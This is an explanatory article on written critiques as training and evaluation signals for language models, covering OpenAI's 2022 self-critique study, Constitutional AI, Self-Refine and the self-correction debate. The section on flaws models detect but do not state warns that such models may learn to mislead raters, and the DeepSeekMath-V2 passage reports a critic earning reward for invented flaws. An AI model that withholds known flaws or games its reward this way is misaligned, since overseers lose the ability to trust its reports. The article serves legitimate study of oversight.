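# Natural-language critiques from humans and language models as training and evaluation signals

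## What a written critique is and how it is used

A critique is a written judgement that names a response's flaws, merits or possible improvements. In work on large language models, the response is usually text that a model wrote, such as a summary, a piece of code or an answer to a question. A critic is a person or model that writes critiques, and a critic model is a language model trained or prompted to write them. A self-critique is a model's critique of its own response. Developers use critiques to train and evaluate language models, alongside scores and preference labels, which record quality much more briefly.

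Suppose someone asks a language model when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, who walked on the surface and how long they stayed outside. The model answers that the craft landed on 16 July 1969 and that Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins all walked on the Moon. An annotator, a person who judges such answers, gives this one 3 out of 10. The annotator then reads a second answer, which has the same wrong date but names only Armstrong and Aldrin and says they spent about two and a half hours outside. The annotator marks the second answer as better, which is a preference label. The annotator then writes a critique of the first answer: "Apollo 11 launched on 16 July and landed on 20 July. Collins stayed in orbit. The answer leaves out the time spent outside, about two and a half hours."

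A score of 3 out of 10 would fit thousands of bad answers to this question, so a model that learns only from the score has to find out by trial which part of its answer lost points. Both answers contain the same error in the date, so the preference label carries no information about it. The critique locates each fault and supplies the correction. *Feedback Descent* (2025), a paper on improving texts through written comments, says a preference label carries at most one bit per pair; by the same arithmetic, a ten-point score carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places written feedback between a score and a full demonstration, because it holds more information than a number and costs less than a complete correct answer.

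The extra information helps only if it is true. If the annotator had written that the landing took place on 21 July, a model that followed the critique would have replaced one wrong date with another.

### Scores, preferences and the models that produce them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference labels central to language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preferences between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to them. Third, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

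A reward model predicts how good a response is. The usual kind takes a question and a response and returns a single number, r. Training turns the difference between two such numbers into a prediction about the annotator:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if A's number is 2 higher, it is about 0.88. Training lowers −log P over all the labelled pairs, which raises the numbers for preferred responses and lowers those for rejected ones, without using the annotator's reasons.

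In AI feedback, a model replaces the human annotator and writes the scores, preferences or critiques. The obvious advantage is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference costs about a dollar or more, and one from a leading model less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias. A model's labels are consistent but biased, for instance towards its own responses, and this bias does not average out as the dataset grows.

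An LLM judge is a language model instructed to assess one response or compare two. Its score or preference is the verdict, and any explanation that supports the verdict is a critique. Under a well-known 2023 prompt written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge gives a short explanation first and then its verdict. A generative reward model also writes a critique before its verdict, and developers use it in place of a reward model that returns only a number.

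### Four uses

A critique can help a human rater. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) showed raters a model's critiques as they looked for flaws in summaries. The design assumes that checking a criticism is easier than finding the flaw without help. A rater who knows little about spaceflight can confirm in a minute that Collins stayed in orbit, but might never have thought to doubt the original answer. The rater still makes the final judgement, which is good only if they reject the false criticisms.

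A critique can also guide a refinement, which is a new version of a response. The developer puts the question, the answer and the critique into one prompt, and the model rewrites the answer. This does not change the model's parameters, so the next person who asks about Apollo 11 may well get the old mistake. Some developers therefore also train on the refinements, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI, where a model criticises and revises its responses using written principles.

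Critiques can be used to train two kinds of model. A critic model learns to write critiques from examples that pair an answer with a critique of it. A model that answers questions can also learn from critiques, in several ways. Song and colleagues train a model to produce, from the question alone, the kind of answer it could previously give only after reading a critique. In a second method, the model learns to predict the critique itself.

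Finally, a critique can precede a verdict, as it does in LLM judges and generative reward models. Spelling out the faults first is meant to help the judge reach a better-founded score. According to *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), developers typically then discard the critique and train only on the score.

The annotator's three sentences on Apollo 11 could serve all four purposes, so the methods are hard to classify by their content. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through natural-language feedback, classifies them by when the language is used. Language can define the task before work begins, for example when a written goal is turned into a reward function. It can act at inference time, while the model is producing a response, without changing the model's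 parameters. It can also act during training and change the parameters permanently. Refinement belongs to the inference category, while critiques used as training text and verdicts used as rewards belong to the training category.

The survey also places training methods on a scale by how much they compress the critique. Some methods keep the whole critique and train on it together with the question and the refinement. Others use the judgement only to filter which responses enter the training data. Some keep a score for each step of a chain of reasoning, and preference methods keep only one comparison per pair. Tayal and colleagues think cheap labels from models increasingly justify the information lost in preference methods. They also warn that a model trained on full critiques may learn to obey wrong ones.

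The scheme is useful, though the survey acknowledges that some of its boundaries are unclear. Constitutional AI appears under both inference and training. All three stages concern language that a model receives, so a critique written for a human rater has no natural place in the scheme until the rater's judgement enters the training data.

### Measuring a critique

Tayal and colleagues expect the field's bottleneck to move from generating feedback to verifying it. Researchers have at least five ways to verify feedback, and these can rank the same two critiques differently.

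Precision and recall, two measures of critique quality, are named after measures in information retrieval. Precision is the share of a critique's claims that are true, and recall is the share of the response's flaws that the critique finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a critique needs high precision and high recall to score well.

The first Apollo answer has three flaws: the wrong date, the error about Collins and the missing duration. Suppose a short critique makes two claims, that the date is wrong and that Collins stayed in orbit, while a long critique makes eight. The long critique reports all three flaws and adds a nitpick, a true but unimportant criticism, that the answer gives no time zone for the date. It also includes four hallucinated flaws, which are flaws that a critique reports but the response does not have: that the year should be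 1968, that the mission was Apollo 10, that Collins was not in the crew, and that Aldrin stepped out before Armstrong.

| Critique | Claims | True claims | Precision | Flaws found | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Long | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The long critique has higher recall but lower precision than the short one. The nitpick raises its precision, which would be 3/7, or 0.43, without that claim. Which critique is better depends on who reads it. A rater with time to check eight claims learns of a flaw that the short critique missed, whereas a model that follows every instruction will change 1969 to 1968. OpenAI measured the same tradeoff between finding bugs and inventing them in code review, using a critic model called CriticGPT. When Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward for recall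 alone in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, it learned to pile up criticisms and its benchmark results fell.

Nobody has a full list of the flaws in an answer unless the example was invented, so Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a reference critique for each answer. They then broke the critiques into their smallest self-contained claims. Precision was the share of a critique's claims that GPT-4 judged factual, and recall was the share of the reference critique's claims that the critique covered. Human critiques had the highest precision, at 83 per cent, against 81 for GPT-3.5 and 76 for AUTO-J, an open critic model. The order was reversed on recall, with 61 per cent for people, 64 for GPT-3.5 and 71 for AUTO-J. Length explains much of the reversal. In the test data a human critique contained 3.3 claims on average,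 a model's 8.1 and GPT-4's reference 7.0, so a person who wrote down only the three points that mattered lost recall for every other point in GPT-4's reference. Sun and colleagues also warn that recall suits creative tasks poorly, because there are many good suggestions to make about a poem and no reference critique could include them all.

Another approach is to ask people which critiques they value. Saunders and colleagues asked raters whether each critique was valid and helpful. Unlike a count of true claims, such ratings can reflect importance, since a rater will usually see that the time zone matters less than the date. But a rater who does not check the facts may approve of a fluent critique that describes a flaw that doesn't exist.

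A more practical test is whether the answer improves when a model follows the critique. *RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by whether the corrected solution is right. Sun and colleagues found some evidence that the two kinds of measure are linked. When GPT-4 revised answers using critiques, those with higher F1 scores tended to produce better refinements, according to both human judges and GPT-4. A weakness of this test is that a capable model can repair an answer without any help. In *RealCritic* the same model writes the critique and the correction, so it may solve the problem from scratch and get credit for a poor critique. Saunders and colleagues addressed this by also collecting direct refinements, which the model writes from the answer alone. Only the difference in quality between the two kinds of refinement can be credited to the critique.

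The commonest measure of an LLM judge is whether its verdicts agree with people's. Because two judges will sometimes agree by luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two judges each choose the first answer half the time, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 80 per cent gives a kappa of 0.6. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators who graded the accuracy of answers. The models it classed as human-like scored between 0.781 and 0.816, so on that task they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

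Such results do not hold for every task. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three LLM judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on the agreement coefficient α). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The human scores may partly explain this, since an average of three people who barely agree is unreliable.

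Kappa is calculated only from verdicts, so even perfect agreement does not measure the quality of the critiques. A judge that preferred the second Apollo answer because it was longer would still match the annotator's label. Precision and recall can have the same limitation. *CriticBench* (2024) uses them to measure how well a model sorts answers into right and wrong, so a model that rejected the Apollo answer on the ground that the landing took place in 1968 would get full credit. With only two options to choose from, a judge can quite often be right for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 26 per cent of the correct preferences of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

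## OpenAI's 2022 experiment with self-critiques of summaries

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well a model tells good answers from bad with how well it explains the difference. RLHF depends on people noticing what is wrong with an answer, so they worried that it would reward answers with the kinds of flaws that raters keep missing. They wanted to know whether a model could point raters to such flaws, even in its own answers.

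### One model and six tasks

Most of the experiments used topic-based summarisation, in which a model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it. In one example, the narrator of a short story describes a quiet king who gives no orders, does all the work himself and takes the narrator adventuring. The narrator ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve". The answer to a question about the story's setting misses that the king is a Minecraft character.

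| Task | What the model receives | What it produces | Minecraft example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Passage and question | A summary | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom |
| Critiqueability | The same, plus an answer | Yes or no: does the answer have a flaw? | Yes |
| Critique | The same, plus an answer | A written critique | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
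| Helpfulness | The same, plus an answer and a critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |
| Conditional refinement | The same, plus an answer and a critique | A new answer that deals with the critique | The kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft" |
| Direct refinement | The same, plus an answer | A new answer, without a critique to guide it | None given |

For the two yes-or-no tasks, Saunders and colleagues used the model's probabilities and ignored which word it would actually have written:

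critiqueability score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. A critique's helpfulness score uses the same formula.

Contractors produced the training data in three rounds. In the first, they wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for about 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, and OpenAI trained a model on these. In the second, they criticised that model's answers, graded each flaw from minor to critical, and wrote a refinement for each critique. An answer counted as flawless only if the contractor had nothing to criticise. In the third, after more training, the model wrote 8 to 16 critiques per answer, and the contractors marked which were helpful. The final training set for summaries held 15,277 critiques, 31,279 critiqueability labels and 41,724 helpfulness labels.

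A single model learned all six tasks by imitation, without reinforcement learning. Any information it extracted from a passage when writing an answer was therefore, in principle, also available when it wrote a critique. The argument below about unstated flaws depends on the tasks sharing one model.

### Critiques as help for raters

For the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues collected three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six raters who had not seen the passage each evaluated one summary, so that each summary was rated once with help from the model and once without.

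The raters had to write down every flaw they could find. Raters who had assistance also saw eight critiques from the model, minus duplicates, with the highest helpfulness scores at the top. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there. They edited only 15.3 per cent of the critiques they used.

| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers in which the rater found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
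| Average rating of model answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading answers | 27% | 45% |
| Share of raters' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

A rater who accepted every suggestion would also report more flaws, so the rise from 54 to 78 per cent proves little by itself. The planted flaws are a firmer test because the people who wrote the misleading summaries recorded what was wrong with them. One such summary stated that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences "by the judges and ministry staff", although the passage gives the ministry no power over judges. The rater without help listed two omissions but missed this error, while the rater with help adopted a model critique that identified it. Raters with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

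The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the raters' critiques were valid. The share of valid critiques barely changed when raters saw the model's critiques, so the raters were not just accepting whatever the model wrote. But they submitted more critiques, and the published averages imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer. The largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions, though raters also found more major and critical flaws. They spent about as long on the task as they did without the model's critiques.

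A developer who collects preference labels needs raters to choose correctly between two answers, and the evidence that critiques help with this is weaker. Saunders and colleagues tested it first, taking the combined judgement of five unaided people as the correct choice. Critiques written by humans made a single rater significantly more accurate. The model's critiques improved accuracy slightly, but within the noise, and the team gave up the experiment because it needed so much labelling.

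For answers in which people had found flaws, raters also judged human critiques helpful substantially more often than the model's. The model's critiques were helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model without special training in criticism. Two years later, OpenAI reported the opposite order for code review, where raters preferred a model's critiques to human ones. Such judgments are somewhat unreliable. When two people compared a pair of critiques, they agreed on which was better only about 75 per cent of the time, the same rate as when they compared answers.

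Summaries also left little room for critiques to help. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. OpenAI hoped critiques would help more on tasks that raters cannot easily judge alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested that hope with a weaker model in the rater's place. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, and the weaker one judged whether the solution was correct. In one condition the judge read only the solver's defence, and in another it also read a critique by a second copy of the stronger model. Adding the critique raised the judge's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions) by 14 to 16 points in three pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. A single critique worked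 as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this did not guarantee that it was a useful critic. The critic helped where it judged the solution better than the weaker model did alone and the weaker model actually checked the criticism. In one failure, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The weaker model drew up a table of checks, treated the program as having a special case for n = 0 that was not in the code, and dismissed the warning. People can make the same mistake, and roughly three in ten of the critiques the 2022 raters submitted were invalid, whether or not they had help.

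### Model size and refinement

Saunders and colleagues trained five models of different capability and found that the larger ones wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Raters found no flaws in more than 30 per cent of the strongest model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of the weakest model's. As the models became more capable, their critiquing improved by more than enough to offset this added difficulty.

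The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, including adding six-digit numbers and sorting words alphabetically. The team saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold if reinforcement learning were used to improve both the answers and the critiques.

OpenAI also tested whether the critiques improved the summaries. The model wrote several critiques of its summary, picked the one with the highest helpfulness score and rewrote the summary to address it. In large models, rewriting from a critique beat a single rewrite without one, but only when the critique was chosen as the best of several. Small models barely improved their summaries by either method.

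The computation used to write eight critiques could instead be used to write more answers or refinements. Writing eight fresh answers and keeping the one with the lowest critiqueability score worked about as well as critique-guided refinement. Writing eight direct refinements of the same answer and selecting by the same score seemed to work better, though the data were noisy. The advantage of critiques over a single direct refinement may therefore come more from generating several options and selecting among them than from the critiques' content. In the following years, researchers disputed whether self-critique improves answers in general.

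### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

The strength of the critiqueability score as a way of choosing answers raises an awkward question. If the model's yes-or-no probabilities can identify a poor summary, its critiques should be able to name the flaw. To find out whether they do, Saunders and colleagues measured three abilities of the same model on one scale, the quality of the answer that each ability leads to:

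1. **G, the generator.** The model writes one answer.
2. **D, the discriminator.** The model writes two answers, and the experimenters keep the one with the lower critiqueability score.
3. **C, the critic.** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the experimenters keep the answer that comes off better.

Suppose the model writes two summaries of the Minecraft story, and only the second mentions the game. The critiqueability scores are 0.8 and 0.3, so D keeps the second. The critique of the first summary is about unclear pronouns, and the person rejects it. The critique of the second is about a small omission and is correct. C therefore keeps the first summary, which is worse. The model's critiques didn't enable the person to pick the better summary, even though its scores ranked the two correctly.

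One way to measure each ability is to compare the chosen answer with the first of the two, counting a tie as half a win. A random choice scores 0.5 on average. A perfect choice averages 0.75, because half the time the first answer is better and ties with itself (0.5), and half the time the second answer is better and wins (1). The CD gap is the discriminator's score minus the critic's.

The CD gap was positive on summaries. Larger models improved at both critique and discrimination, but the gap stayed roughly constant. It was also positive on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the model must find values that make a logical formula true. It was negative on addition and reading-comprehension questions, where the critiques led to better choices than the scores did.

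The gap between D (discrimination) and C (critique) can be negative, meaning C is higher, because C gets outside help. In the addition task, a critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one, and a program then checks the claim. A bad guess therefore lowers C only a little, whereas nobody corrects D's score. People checked the critiques of summaries in the same way, and C was still lower than D.

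OpenAI concluded from this that the models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate". The argument is that the same network was trained to produce both the score and the critique, so the critic has all the information that the discriminator has. If the conclusion is right, a rater who relies on the critiques will approve some answers that the model's own score would mark as flawed, and a model trained on those approvals may learn to mislead.

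The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a high score to the model's knowledge of a flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might recognise a contractor by writing style and have learned that this contractor's summaries tend to contain flaws. The model could then give the Minecraft summary a high score without having detected any flaw in it, and a critique would have no unstated flaw to reveal. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026), a philosophical paper on AI systems that assess their own conclusions, raises a similar difficulty about more recent evidence. Researchers have found signals inside models that track whether an answer is correct, but no study has yet measured a signal that tracks whether the reasoning behind it was sound.

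Chance in sampling explains part of the gap between C and D. The basic version of C uses one critique per answer, and the model might produce a better one if sampled again. C improved when people saw eight critiques of each answer, but it still seemed to fall short of D.

The two abilities also differ in form, since D uses a probability and C uses text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how much that can matter. They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "YES" every time and was right in exactly half the cases, so its text alone suggested that it could not do the task. Yet in a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, its preference for "YES" over "NO" was stronger for the valid one about 89 per cent of the time. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised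 accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

Some of D's lead in 2022 could have come from the same source, but probably not all of it. Saunders and colleagues also ran a test in which both methods used a probability. The model had to pick the honest summary from a pair in which the other was misleading, using either the critiqueability score or the helpfulness score of its best critique. The helpfulness method improved with more critiques but levelled off below the critiqueability method. This comparison still favours D somewhat, because the helpfulness score ignores severity, so a well-founded nitpick can outscore a serious flaw.

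Models may also contain information that even their output probabilities do not reveal. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested this on factual questions with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. The probes ranked answers better than any measure based on the model's outputs in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by an average of 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and 14 per cent for Meta's Llama. Villuri and colleagues found a much smaller advantage on their logic task, and it almost vanished in the largest model they tested. The 2022 gap does not depend on whether models contain such information, because the critiqueability score is itself an output probability.

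### The same gap in newer models

Mathematical proofs allow a cleaner measurement, because experts can establish where a proof goes wrong. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by models and had mathematicians mark the errors. Other models then judged each proof and explained their verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3 per cent of the invalid proofs. When its explanation also had to agree with the experts' analysis, the figure fell to 55.1 per cent, so about a quarter of its correct rejections lacked an adequate reason. Across the 11 models and settings, the average drop was 12.3 percentage points.

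The verdict and the explanation are both text here, so this result does not have the difference in form that complicates the 2022 one. But a model can also reject an invalid proof by luck. GPT-5.5 rejected 21 per cent of the valid proofs too, and a model that sees errors where there are none will sometimes do so in a proof that is wrong for another reason. The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 are consistent with this explanation. It rejected less than 4 per cent of valid proofs, and its score on invalid ones fell only from 37.9 to 35.0 per cent when the explanation counted. It missed most of the errors, but when it rejected an invalid proof, its reason was nearly always sound.

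Results on medical notes are closer to the negative gaps of 2022. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), 15 models examined pairs of notes, one of which contained an error. On one dataset, the models cited the faulty sentence 69 per cent of the time on average, against 12.6 per cent for random guessing. But they often failed to tell the two notes apart, most commonly by calling both wrong. In 38 per cent of those cases, on average, the model had cited the relevant sentence in both notes. The models could often find the relevant sentence without correctly judging whether it was wrong, although citing a sentence is less than a full critique.

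*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of unstated knowledge. The researchers inserted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the written reasoning of models that work through a problem before they answer. On school word problems, three models from DeepSeek's R1 family left the error uncorrected in their reasoning but still gave the correct final answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6 per cent. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not simply solving the problem again.

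That silent correction largely disappeared when the errors were the models' own. Without planted errors, a correct answer followed faulty reasoning in at most 1.9 per cent of questions. The smallest of the three models, which had that figure, recovered from roughly one in nine of its own faulty lines of reasoning. This is a problem for self-critique, because a model cannot report its own mistakes if it does not detect them.

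Training can help when a model reaches the right verdict for bad reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that a model trained only to give proofs the right score could earn full reward while reporting flaws that did not exist. They trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and made the first model's reward depend on this check too. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model was used both to set the reward and to measure this improvement, so part of the gain may reflect quirks in how it judges critiques.

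## Constitutional AI and the dispute over self-correction

In OpenAI's main experiment on summaries, human raters read the model's critiques and could reject false ones. Six months later, in December 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which described a method without that safeguard. A model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and Anthropic then trained a second model on the rewritten versions.

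Anthropic designed Constitutional AI to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. In the company's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, and the assistant learned to answer sensitive questions with phrases like "I can't answer that". Constitutional AI replaces human labels of harmfulness with a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

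### Critique and revision, step by step

The process starts with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful response. It then critiques and revises its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Each principle consists of an instruction to critique the answer and an instruction to revise it. For example, under one principle the model identifies anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal in its answer, and then removes it.

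In one of the published examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

| Round | The model's critique | The answer after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Go when the store is busy, take small items such as candy and batteries, and avoid security tags |
| 1 | The answer gives practical advice on committing a crime | Advises against theft and suggests assistance programmes or food banks |
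| 2 | The answer is "perfect" | Almost the same |
| 3 | The answer should point out that theft is illegal and discourage it more strongly | Adds that theft harms other people and the user, and asks the user not to steal |
| 4 | Talk of illegality may be too intense for young children | Calls stealing wrong and hurtful, and no longer mentions the law |

The first critique correctly identifies the main fault, and the first revision fixes it. The later critiques are much worse. The third reports a flaw that isn't there, since the answer already described stealing as illegal. The fourth raises a concern about young children, though nothing in the question suggests that a child asked it, and the resulting revision drops a true and relevant point. Bai and colleagues found more generally that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones made minor improvements at best.

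Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and a model wrote another 140,335. Four rounds of critique and revision per prompt produced about 731,000 revisions. Anthropic used them to fine-tune a pretrained model, which had so far learned only to predict text. The training examples paired each prompt with a revision and left out the critiques, so the new model learned to give the revised kind of answer without writing a critique first. To keep it useful, Anthropic added the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts to the training data.

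Crowdworkers found the new model less harmful than the helpful model that had written the revisions, but more harmful than a model trained on human labels of harm. It was also less helpful than either.

### What the critiques contributed

Bai and colleagues also had the model revise its answers without writing a critique first. A reward model trained on human judgements scored both kinds of revision for harmlessness. Critiques led to better revisions in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones, though the scores with critiques were always slightly higher. The paper's introduction credits critiques with improving harmlessness and does not mention this limit.

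Large models could do without the critique, probably because the revision instruction was already to remove harmful content. A model that recognises such content can remove it without first writing down what is wrong. This would also explain why revisions helped even when the critiques were poor. Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

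They kept the critiques anyway, partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That is a weak reason if the model would have made the same changes without them. In the second round of the grocery example, the critique contained no objections, but the model still reworded the answer.

The second stage of Constitutional AI uses AI preferences. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a harmful prompt. Another model compares the answers against a principle, and the probabilities it assigns to each being the less harmful one become the preference label. Anthropic collected 182,831 such comparisons, mixed them with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used that model for reinforcement learning.

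In the basic version of the reinforcement learning stage, no model writes a critique or a revision. In a variant, the judging model reasons in writing before it chooses a response, which made the final assistant slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful. Reinforcement learning produced the method's best results on harmlessness, beating both the first-stage model and the models trained on human labels. Constitutional AI's overall success is therefore poor evidence that its critiques are useful.

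### Self-Refine

The same loop can run without training. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with three separate prompts for the first answer, the feedback and the refinement. The feedback prompt contains example critiques that point to particular words and propose a particular change. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, for instance, the critique is that the loop is slow and should be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2. The model receives all its earlier answers and critiques when it writes the next version, and the loop stops after at most four rounds.

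Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, performance rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The results for GPT-4 show how much this varied:

| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
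| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The rows use different measures. The conversation figures are the percentages of comparisons that each version won, so they add up to 100, while the mathematics figures are percentages of problems solved.

Some of the gain came from the content of the critiques. ChatGPT sped up 24.8 per cent of programs when it rewrote them without feedback, 26.0 per cent with a vague instruction to improve efficiency, and 27.5 per cent with specific feedback. The difference between no feedback and specific feedback was larger for acronyms, at 48.0 against 56.4. Human judges also preferred the refined answers to four fresh answers from the same model, so having more attempts does not fully explain the benefit. The refinement results in OpenAI's earlier summary experiment were less favourable to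 critiques.

Poor feedback limited self-correction in mathematics. Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 per cent of the solutions, and that accuracy rose by more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. They also examined 35 failed refinements from mathematics and code. The critique misplaced the error in 33 per cent and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 per cent. The model received good advice but carried it out badly in only 6 per cent.

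Researchers still build loops of this kind. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), a model rates a summary for clarity, accuracy and coverage, explains each rating in a sentence or two, and then rewrites the summary to fix the problems it reported.

### The case against self-correction

Seven months after Self-Refine, a group from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) that such loops did not work for reasoning. They asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer in the first place.

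Huang and colleagues noticed that several earlier successes had relied on the answer key. In those experiments, researchers checked each answer against the key and let the model try again only if it was wrong. The model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one, so accuracy could not fall. They repeated the experiments with the answer key and then without it. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, a setting they named intrinsic self-correction. The model answered, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

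The tests were GSM8K (school word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts).

| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds with the answer key | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
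| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The answer key can make a method look much better than it is. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed again among the options it had not yet tried would fix half of its wrong answers in two rounds. This would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent without any useful critique, close to the 89.7 per cent it actually reached.

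Without the key, the result depends on two rates. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, q the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and p the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)q

and self-correction helps only if q/p is greater than a/(1 − a). GPT-4 started at 95.5 per cent on GSM8K, so it had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. The answer key sets p to zero. A good model has few errors to fix and many right answers to lose, so even a fairly accurate critic can do harm.

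The wording of the prompt can make a model more likely to report a mistake in its answer. One prompt told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. In a question about gift bags, the model had subtracted the absent guests twice, and the prompt led it to find this mistake. In another question, it had correctly worked out that a man spends $75 on yogurt, but the same prompt led it to report a mistake that wasn't there.

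Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral wordings with two other models. Llama-2's accuracy on CommonSenseQA still fell from 64 per cent to between 36.5 and 43 per cent after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo lost only 0.5 to 3 points on 200 questions from each of two tests, so its smallest loss was a single question. None of the four models improved. The evidence that self-correction lowered accuracy is strong for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 but rather weak for GPT-4-Turbo.

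The paper raises two further objections to unfair comparisons. One is that a self-correction loop uses several responses, so the method it is compared with should be allowed the same number. On GSM8K, three copies of a model debated their answers, producing nine responses in total, and reached 83.0 per cent accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2 per cent.

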